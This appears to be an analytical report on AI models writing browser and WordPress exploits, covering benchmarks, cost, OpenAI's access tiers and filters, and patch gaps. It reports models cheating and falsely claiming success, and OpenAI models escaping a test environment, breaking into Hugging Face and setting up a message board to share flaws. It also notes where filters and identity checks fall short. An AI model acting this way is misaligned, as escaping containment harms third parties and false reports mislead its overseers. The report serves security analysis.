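OpenAI does not say how long this took, what it cost or how much its researchers helped. The result is good evidence that a model built on Sol can find serious new flaws in V8, but it is little evidence of whether the model could do so without an expert.

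The extra training did not improve the model's score on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws. Within the usual 300 turns, ordinary Sol did better and used tokens more efficiently, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. Finding a flaw and exploiting one are evidently different enough that security training can help with one more than the other.

### XBOW's full chain

XBOW's exploit got through both of Chrome's sandboxes on Windows, so loading a web page was enough for the attacker's code to run on the user's computer. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, its top reward. Hacktron's July exploit has no such outside confirmation.

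XBOW built the chain between 2 and 7 August. Dolan-Gavitt estimates from usage logs that it cost roughly $40,000. That is about 25 times what Hacktron spent on Sol Ultra. The estimate excludes salaries and the months of earlier work that The Hacker News describes. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months.

That first chain must have been under way before Sol went on general sale in July, so the drop from two months to six days probably reflects the team's experience as well as a better model. One of the flaws the team was relying on turned out to be already known to Google. The researchers had built the exploit in separate parts and had replacements ready, so they could swap that part and keep the rest.

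Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a full chain took a team of four about six to nine months. Playtech reports that XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, said a former intelligence-agency specialist had given him a figure of about six months. Both figures are recollections rather than measurements, but they roughly agree with Calif's estimate.

XBOW's researchers split the work into parallel searches with narrow goals, such as finding a way out of the V8 sandbox, rather than asking one agent for a finished exploit. They chose the targets, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which parts to combine. The agents searched the code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts. By Pedhapati's account, Sol Ultra's main agent did most of the managing itself in Hacktron's run.

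The task may have needed human managers because it was harder. When OpenAI used Sol to search for unknown flaws, it did not get a full exploit chain. XBOW got one from the same model a few weeks later, with researchers supplying the kind of judgement that OpenAI thought Sol lacked. This suggests expert direction made a large difference, but XBOW may also have succeeded by spending more or being better prepared.

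### WordPress in ten hours

Pedhapati suggested in July that a model as strong as Sol Ultra could plausibly turn the fixes for other software into exploits. Six days later, Searchlight Cyber published a result that was more striking because its researcher had given Sol Ultra no fixes. He had deleted WordPress's change history from the copy he supplied and told the model not to look for fixes online.

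The attack worked on a standard WordPress site with no added plugins and required no account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that it combined two flaws and names Adam Kues as the researcher. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) calls it the first attack of its kind on WordPress's core software in almost a decade.

Kues adapted a long prompt that OpenAI had published after Sol solved a well-known mathematical problem. He asked for up to four agents at a time and at least six hours of work. He listed broad areas to explore and told the main agent to keep several different approaches going. He also told it that WordPress contained a flaw of the right kind, although he did not know of one.

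When Kues came back, Sol had found a way to read a site's database. He didn't believe it at first, so he set up a fresh site on another server and asked Sol to steal the administrator's email address. Sol did so in a couple of minutes. He then asked whether the flaw could be used to run code on the server, and about four hours later Sol had found a way. Kues spent the next day trying to understand what it had done.

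He needed much less expertise during the run than XBOW's researchers did, but he used some when he wrote the prompt. He knew from experience that models sometimes cheat by assuming an unlikely set-up, so he specified a typical one. Anyone can now copy the prompt, but a beginner might not have recognised a false result or thought to test it on a fresh site.

The $25 is a share of a $200 monthly subscription, based on Sol using half of one week's allowance. Searchlight Cyber gives no token count, and the same work could have cost much more at the per-token prices that Hacktron and XBOW paid. The figure therefore does not show that WordPress was 64 times cheaper to attack than Chrome.

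WordPress also differs from Chrome as a target, because its flaws were mistakes in logic rather than memory errors and Sol did not have to get past anything like the V8 sandbox. The case supports Pedhapati's claim for programs that are easy to test and have public source code. Calif and Hacktron also reproduced the whole attack within days of the fix, before other versions appeared online, but Searchlight Cyber doesn't say whether they used AI.

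The best evidence for programs without public source code comes from SRE-Bench, a test in which a model has to work out what a finished program does without seeing its source. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a successor to Sol, reports that Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. Sol could therefore do a good part of the preliminary work on such a program, but the test doesn't show whether it could then build an exploit from an update.

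### One exploit, several models

Hacktron's Harsh Jaiswal made a small comparison that Pedhapati had not, testing Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on an exploit for one known V8 flaw. Opus 4.6 got the exploit working on Jaiswal's own computer but could not adapt it to a live system with a different memory layout. Opus 4.8 managed this with a lot of help. Jaiswal found Opus 4.8 more organised and much less likely to cheat.

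Jaiswal then gave the task to three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kimi 2.7 and GLM 5.2 escaped the V8 sandbox but could not run code, even with hints. DeepSeek v4 Pro got stuck earlier and repeatedly reported success falsely. Jaiswal thought the better two were roughly level with Opus 4.6 and about four months behind the leading models. The comparison with Opus 4.6 looks slightly generous, because Opus 4.6 had completed the exploit on his own computer.

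Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports similar estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, which placed GLM 5.2's hacking ability between that of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Those two models came out four to seven months before GLM 5.2.

Grok 4.5, which had failed Pedhapati's task, finished Jaiswal's without hints in under two hours. Jaiswal had already chosen the flaw, and the version of Chrome was ten major releases older than Pedhapati's. A model's success with one V8 exploit is therefore a poor predictor of its success with another.

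### Benchmark scores since July

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Its announcement includes these scores on the two main exploit tests:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | 30.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not given | 28.4% |

Sol's ExploitBench score is five points higher than the one OpenAI published in July, so small differences between models in these tables mean little, but Astra's lead is too large to dismiss for that reason.

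Gooding (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra's score combines five attempts at each flaw, and that Astra may have read about some of the flaws during training. A perfect score therefore does not mean that Astra can exploit any V8 flaw. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, remembered a different one and used that instead.

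OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra ran its own code far more often than Sol did, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's announcement gives rates of 39 per cent for Astra and 5.5 per cent for Sol. Memorisation does not explain all of the drop from Astra's 100 per cent on ExploitBench, because ExploitBench also gives points for partial progress.

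Sol's success rate was low on the fixed list of flaws in OpenAI's test. For Hacktron, Sol Ultra was probably working from fixes of about the same age, but it could choose its flaws, combine them and keep going for three days. Attackers usually have the same freedom. A model that fails on most recent flaws may still build an exploit if it can find a few that suit it.

### A browser exploit without expert direction

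OpenAI's own assessment of Astra came closest to testing work without expert direction. OpenAI gave the model a browser's source code, working copies of the browser and standard research tools. Astra could also search the web and use up to 64 sub-agents. Gooding reports that human experts supervised for safety and checked the findings, but OpenAI barred them from suggesting ideas or steering the research.

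Astra found several previously unknown flaws and built a full exploit chain in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the exploit to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate assessment, Astra took less than 12 hours to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-defended operating system.

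OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI has not named the browser or given the cost, and outsiders cannot check the exploit while the flaws may still be unpatched. The exploit is still much stronger evidence of independent work than Pedhapati's, because the rules barred people from suggesting ideas, while Pedhapati gave "limited nudges".

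Outside tests also showed a large improvement but did not repeat the browser assessment. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts at long attack scenarios, compared with 27 per cent for Sol. Gooding notes that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has given GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, a harder test: attacking a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI built without deliberately leaving a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took control of the network in every completed run, without human help, while Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and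 $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, and no human defenders tried to stop them.

The best models can now do much more than Sol Ultra's July exploit showed. Within a month, XBOW went further using the same model with expert guidance, and by September OpenAI had a model that could go further without it.

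### Pedhapati's predictions by December

Pedhapati's April prediction that small, expert teams would gain the most has held up well. Calif needed three people working part-time, and at XBOW and Searchlight Cyber one researcher did most of the human work. He also correctly predicted that later models would need less help than Opus 4.6.

Pedhapati's July claim that exploit development is "largely a solved problem" was too strong for Sol, given its results on recent V8 flaws and how much direction XBOW gave it. The claim is closer to the truth for Astra, which he can fairly count in his favour because he limited the claim to models at Sol's level or above. But Astra also makes it harder to defend his view that judgement will stay human, because in OpenAI's assessment the model had to decide for itself which leads to follow.

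Security professionals ran all of these exploit projects, so none of them tested the prediction in Hacktron's April post that unskilled attackers would eventually be able to break into unpatched software. OpenAI's experts could not direct Astra's research, but they prepared its tools and noticed that its first success was against a weakened browser. A beginner might have missed this and stopped with an exploit that did not work on users' computers.

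Some evidence comes from easier targets. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* reports that a criminal's agents broke into company websites on instructions of fewer than 100 characters, but it does not establish how skilled the criminal was. Testing the prediction for browsers would require giving beginners and experts the same model, outdated browser and budget, then counting how many in each group produced a working exploit.

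## Who can use such models, and how quickly fixes reach users

To attack someone with an n-day exploit for Chrome, a beginner needs a model that will write the exploit and a victim whose software still lacks the fix. AI companies have some control over whether a model will write exploits, at least for the models they run themselves. Whether a victim's software has the fix depends on Google, the makers of apps that contain Chrome's engine, and users who put off updates.

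### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6

At first only a few companies could use GPT-5.6. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026) describes the preview of 26 June as part of OpenAI's ongoing discussions with the US government. OpenAI released the model to the public two weeks later, with several layers of protection described in its safety report.

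OpenAI trained Sol to refuse requests for help with malicious attacks and with some kinds of research that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Users may still ask for help with learning about security, debugging, or searching for flaws when a person leads the search. While Sol is writing an answer, another system monitors the model's internal activity for signs that harmful content is coming, and can pause the answer for a closer check. A fast filter also passes conversations about hacking to a slower model, which determines whether to block them. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly cause concern.

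OpenAI says these safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models. They also hinder some legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model. In a deliberately difficult test, the filters caught 80.6 per cent of the risky cybersecurity examples. OpenAI does not expect any one layer to catch everything. It argues that severe harm requires a series of successful steps, so safeguards that miss one step can still stop a later one.

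For users outside OpenAI's trusted access programme, the filters are supposed to restrict "chained exploit development", which means building exploits from several flaws. Sol Ultra did this for three days in Hacktron's experiment.

### Blue, Red and the August test

In July the programme was called Trusted Access for Cyber. Security professionals could verify their identity or apply as an organisation to get help with more sensitive work. OpenAI still monitored them and blocked the most dangerous requests.

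On 10 August OpenAI announced two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue provides general models such as Sol without the outer filters that can block legitimate defensive work. Daybreak Red provides models with extra security training, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had found new flaws in V8. OpenAI controls both tiers through identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations. From September it also required individual members to sign in with a physical security key.

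OpenAI measured how often each model would respond to advanced requests, such as developing an exploit chain, getting past a login check or gaining extra privileges on a computer.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference, so nearly all of Sol's refusals in this test must have come from its own training. That is why OpenAI trained a separate model for Red instead of switching off more filters. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the figures as the share of requests that each model "responded to". They don't measure skill, because a response may still contain an exploit that does not work.

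### Hacktron's unexplained access

Sol Ultra built a whole renderer exploit for Hacktron, which is surprising if standard Sol completes only 1.5 per cent of such requests. Pedhapati does not say what kind of access he had or whether the model refused any requests.

OpenAI's August announcement partly explains the puzzle. It also includes an ExploitBench result for Sol, labelled "Daybreak Blue", so Sol was writing exploits for known V8 flaws in the same tier where it completed only 2 per cent of the advanced requests. The 2 per cent applies to one set of requests, chosen because models tend to refuse them, and isn't a general rate for exploit development. OpenAI's example of a request that Sol still refuses in Blue is testing an attack on live systems. Pedhapati modelled his task on ExploitBench and ran it on his own copies of V8 and Chrome.

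So Sol would probably have done the work for an approved defender. It is less clear whether it would have done so for an ordinary customer, whose requests also go through the outer filters. Those filters miss some things, but they had many chances to block the work during a three-day run. If Hacktron had no special access, the filters probably either classified this kind of work as acceptable or failed to recognise it, repeatedly.

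Hacktron is a security company with a record in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, so it could plausibly have had trusted access by July. Its only relevant public statement came in November, when Zhang wrote that the partnership with OpenAI would bring "broader frontier-model access through Daybreak Red". "Broader" implies that Hacktron already had some access, but that could have been the ordinary access every paying customer has.

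It is also unclear whether Searchlight Cyber used an ordinary account for its attack on WordPress. Its researcher had a $200 subscription, and Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* comments that Sol, unlike Anthropic's Fable 5, can be used for a fairly broad range of security work. But individuals can also apply for trusted access, so the researcher may have had it.

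Neither Hacktron nor OpenAI appears to have said whether Pedhapati used an ordinary account or had trusted access, which matters a good deal for the risk. If he used an ordinary account, anyone with about $1,600 could have tried the same thing in the week Sol went on sale. If he had trusted access, most attackers would have needed a different model.

### Should more defenders have the strongest models?

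OpenAI argues that many people should have access to such models. In an announcement about Daybreak, it writes that such capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", because almost every organisation depends on software that someone could attack. In its July safety report, OpenAI added that wide access would help defenders more than attackers for the time being, because its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at completing attacks on well-defended targets. It warned that this advantage might shrink.

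It shrank quickly. By September OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, which built a full exploit chain for a browser without expert direction. The argument was also weaker for n-days from the start. A defender with a good model can find an unknown flaw before attackers do and fix it, but the fix for an n-day already exists and still has to reach people's computers. At that point, a model that writes exploits helps an attacker directly, but helps a defender mainly by showing which of many overdue updates is the most urgent.

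That help is still useful because companies have more known weaknesses than they can deal with at once, and a working exploit is the clearest proof that one is urgent. Some researchers think even the current tiers are too strict. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, they complained to TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The August figures support part of their complaint, since Blue barely changed what Sol would do with the most advanced requests.

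Open-weight models also limit how much OpenAI's restrictions can achieve. Jaiswal, the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular estimate that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models. If that gap holds, open-weight models about as capable as Sol should appear between November 2026 and February 2027. Restricting Sol could delay attackers by months, which is useful if people update their software in that time.

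One argument against wide access is that an identity check can't show what someone will do with an exploit, and penetration testers and criminals need the same ones. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, both from misuse and from the models' own behaviour. The second risk was a current concern that summer because some of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference in August that the models had set up a message board to share information about flaws they had found. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had not taken part in the break-in, and it advised Daybreak customers to run such models away from the open internet and important systems.

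As a compromise, OpenAI lets specialists use the models on behalf of other organisations. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. They can use Blue or Red in their work for customers, but the customers do not get the models themselves, which keeps the number of people with direct access small. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) points out that the safeguards vary between jobs, so a customer's protection depends on its contract. Small companies and volunteer projects may also be unable to afford such partners, though many of them maintain widely used software.

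OpenAI does some of that work for free. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to some Red customers in November, found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox. The model also worked on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but the two news sites that The Vanguard USA relies on describe that work differently. CyberScoop wrote that the model developed exploits for 948 flaws, while TechCrunch wrote that it prepared patches for 948 "potential issues" at a cost of $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per issue, less than Hacktron spent on its one exploit.

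Finding and fixing so many flaws makes the newest versions safer, which benefits people who update promptly. But it also produces many n-days, which may leave people who update late worse off than before.

### Three days against a four-week cycle

Hacktron has not published enough to establish the exact patch gap for Pedhapati's own browser. Pedhapati names the version, Chrome 149.0.7827.201, but not its release date or the first release that contained all three fixes. According to Sol's write-up, Chrome's developers had adapted one of the fixes for version 149, so users did not have to wait for version 150 to get it. Either Google had not yet shipped the update with that fix or Pedhapati had not installed it.

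Pedhapati's Chrome was probably one major version behind when his three-day run began, as many people's browsers are. Version 147 reached users on 7 April and version 149 was the latest by 10 June, which fits the four-week cycle that Chromium followed in 2025. On that cycle, version 150 was due around the end of June. Hacktron published on 14 July, so the run must have begun by 11 July. If Pedhapati waited for Sol's general release, it began no earlier than 9 July.

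If fixes become public at random times during the four-week cycle and each one waits for the next major version, the average wait is 14 days. An attacker who needs *t* days to build an exploit then has an average of (28 − *t*)² / 56 days to use it before the release. An expert who needs four weeks has no time left. An attacker who needs one week, as in the April experiment, has about eight days, and one who needs three days has about 11.

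This exaggerates the risk to people who install every update immediately, because Google ships some fixes between major versions, as it apparently did here. But it shows that cutting the work from weeks to days matters much more than cutting it from a week to three days. Even a short gap may not be safe. In Irregular's test of Sol, the software's next release came four days after the fix became public, and Sol had a working exploit within five hours.

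Attackers also have plenty of fixes to choose from. Chrome 149 alone contained 429. Many will have been outside V8 or of little use to an attacker, but Sol Ultra needed only three that worked together.

### Apps that carry an old Chrome

The delay is much longer for Electron apps. In April, when the current version of Chromium was 147, Hacktron listed the versions used by five apps on Pedhapati's computer. The lag in weeks assumes one new version every four weeks.

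| App | Version of Chrome inside | Versions behind | Approximate lag | Process sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 146 | 1 | 4 weeks | On |
| Notion | 144 | 3 | 12 weeks | On |
| Cursor | 142 | 5 | 20 weeks | On |
| Discord | 138 | 9 | 36 weeks | Off for the main window |
| Slack | 132 | 15 | 60 weeks | On |

An attacker targeting Slack's users through a flaw fixed just after version 132 would have had more than a year to prepare. With that much time, it hardly matters whether writing the exploit takes three days or three months. AI matters here mainly because it lowers the cost and skill required, which makes it worthwhile to attack apps that have fewer users or need their own adapted exploit.

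These figures come from one computer, and Pedhapati may not have installed the newest version of every app. An app can also be less vulnerable than its version number suggests, because Electron's developers add some security fixes to older versions. The copy of Chrome 138 that Pedhapati attacked in April was a slightly earlier build than the one inside Discord. Even so, he writes that nothing has changed since his team's research in 2022.

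### What Pedhapati would change

Pedhapati's April post ends with four proposals, though he admits that he does not know what to do. He wants companies to review designs and code for security before they release anything, a service that Hacktron advertises at the bottom of the page. He also wants them to keep an inventory of every important component and its version. He thinks security updates should install automatically, with no option to postpone them, and that Google should perhaps wait to publish V8 fixes until the version of Chrome that contains them has shipped.

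Automatic updates would help ordinary Chrome users the most, provided that Chrome also forced the restarts they put off. Companies have reason to be cautious because an update can break a program they depend on, but they can test updates for a few days without delaying them for months. Automatic updates would help Electron apps less than it seems, since an app can update itself every week and still contain an old browser engine.

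Listing the version of Chrome inside each app takes little effort, and Pedhapati's table is a small example. Such a list would help a company that does not know it is running Slack on a year-old engine. It would help Discord less, because its developers presumably know which version of Electron they use and have other reasons for not updating it. Customers might put more pressure on app makers if they could easily see these versions.

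The most radical proposal is to withhold fixes, which Pedhapati himself says "sounds crazy". His reasoning is that hiding a fix among thousands of other changes worked only while people had to read them all, and a model can read every one. If attackers could not see a fix until Chrome's users had it, they would lose their head start.

But Electron's developers, Cloudflare and other companies also take their fixes from Chromium's public record. If Google held a fix back until Chrome shipped it, they would see it on the same day as attackers, and would still have to adapt it, test it and send it to their own users. This would make Chrome's users safer at the expense of people who use those other products. Google could share fixes privately with the larger projects in advance, but Electron is also open source, so its developers would reveal a fix by adding it to their public code. They would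 have to work in secret too, and smaller projects unknown to Google would get no warning.

Keeping a fix secret until release can also lower its quality, because outsiders who read and test changes beforehand sometimes notice that one is incomplete or causes a new problem. Secrecy wouldn't hide the fix for long after it shipped, either. Attackers could compare the old and new versions of the finished browser, which is harder than reading the source code, but models are getting better at this.

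Delayed publication would also not have stopped the April exploit, because Chrome 147 was already out when Pedhapati and Claude started from its list of fixes, and Discord was nine versions behind. It might have stopped the July exploit if Google had published some of the three fixes but not yet shipped them, but Hacktron's report omits the date that would show whether this was the case. Keeping the fixes public and shipping them sooner would be safer. That would help Chrome's users without taking anything away from other projects, although those projects would have to keep up with more frequent releases.

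### Attacks since September

In April Pedhapati predicted a flood of real attacks using n-day exploits. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. OpenAI's tiers don't restrict the use of open models, and resale lets attackers get around customer identity checks.

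In the first 16 days of October, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins that exposed personal data, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), and many of the break-ins are thought to involve AI. Newsweek reported on 5 December that the FBI had warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

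The British agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The Vanguard USA also mentions attackers using AI to attempt mass exploitation of old flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. This is close to what Pedhapati predicted, but the targets are much easier than Chrome. A criminal who can get into a neglected website with a cheap open model has little reason to spend three days and $1,600 on a renderer exploit.

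It is unclear whether criminals have used a Chrome exploit written by AI. ThreatCluster knew of no attacks using Hacktron's exploit, but it was writing only two days after the report came out. Later cases would be hard to recognise. When Google catches an exploit in use, as it did with a V8 flaw in June, it can identify the flaw, but the code doesn't record who or what wrote it. The clearest evidence would probably come from AI companies searching their own logs or police seizing an attacker's computer. Neither would help much if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a rented machine and deleted the files.
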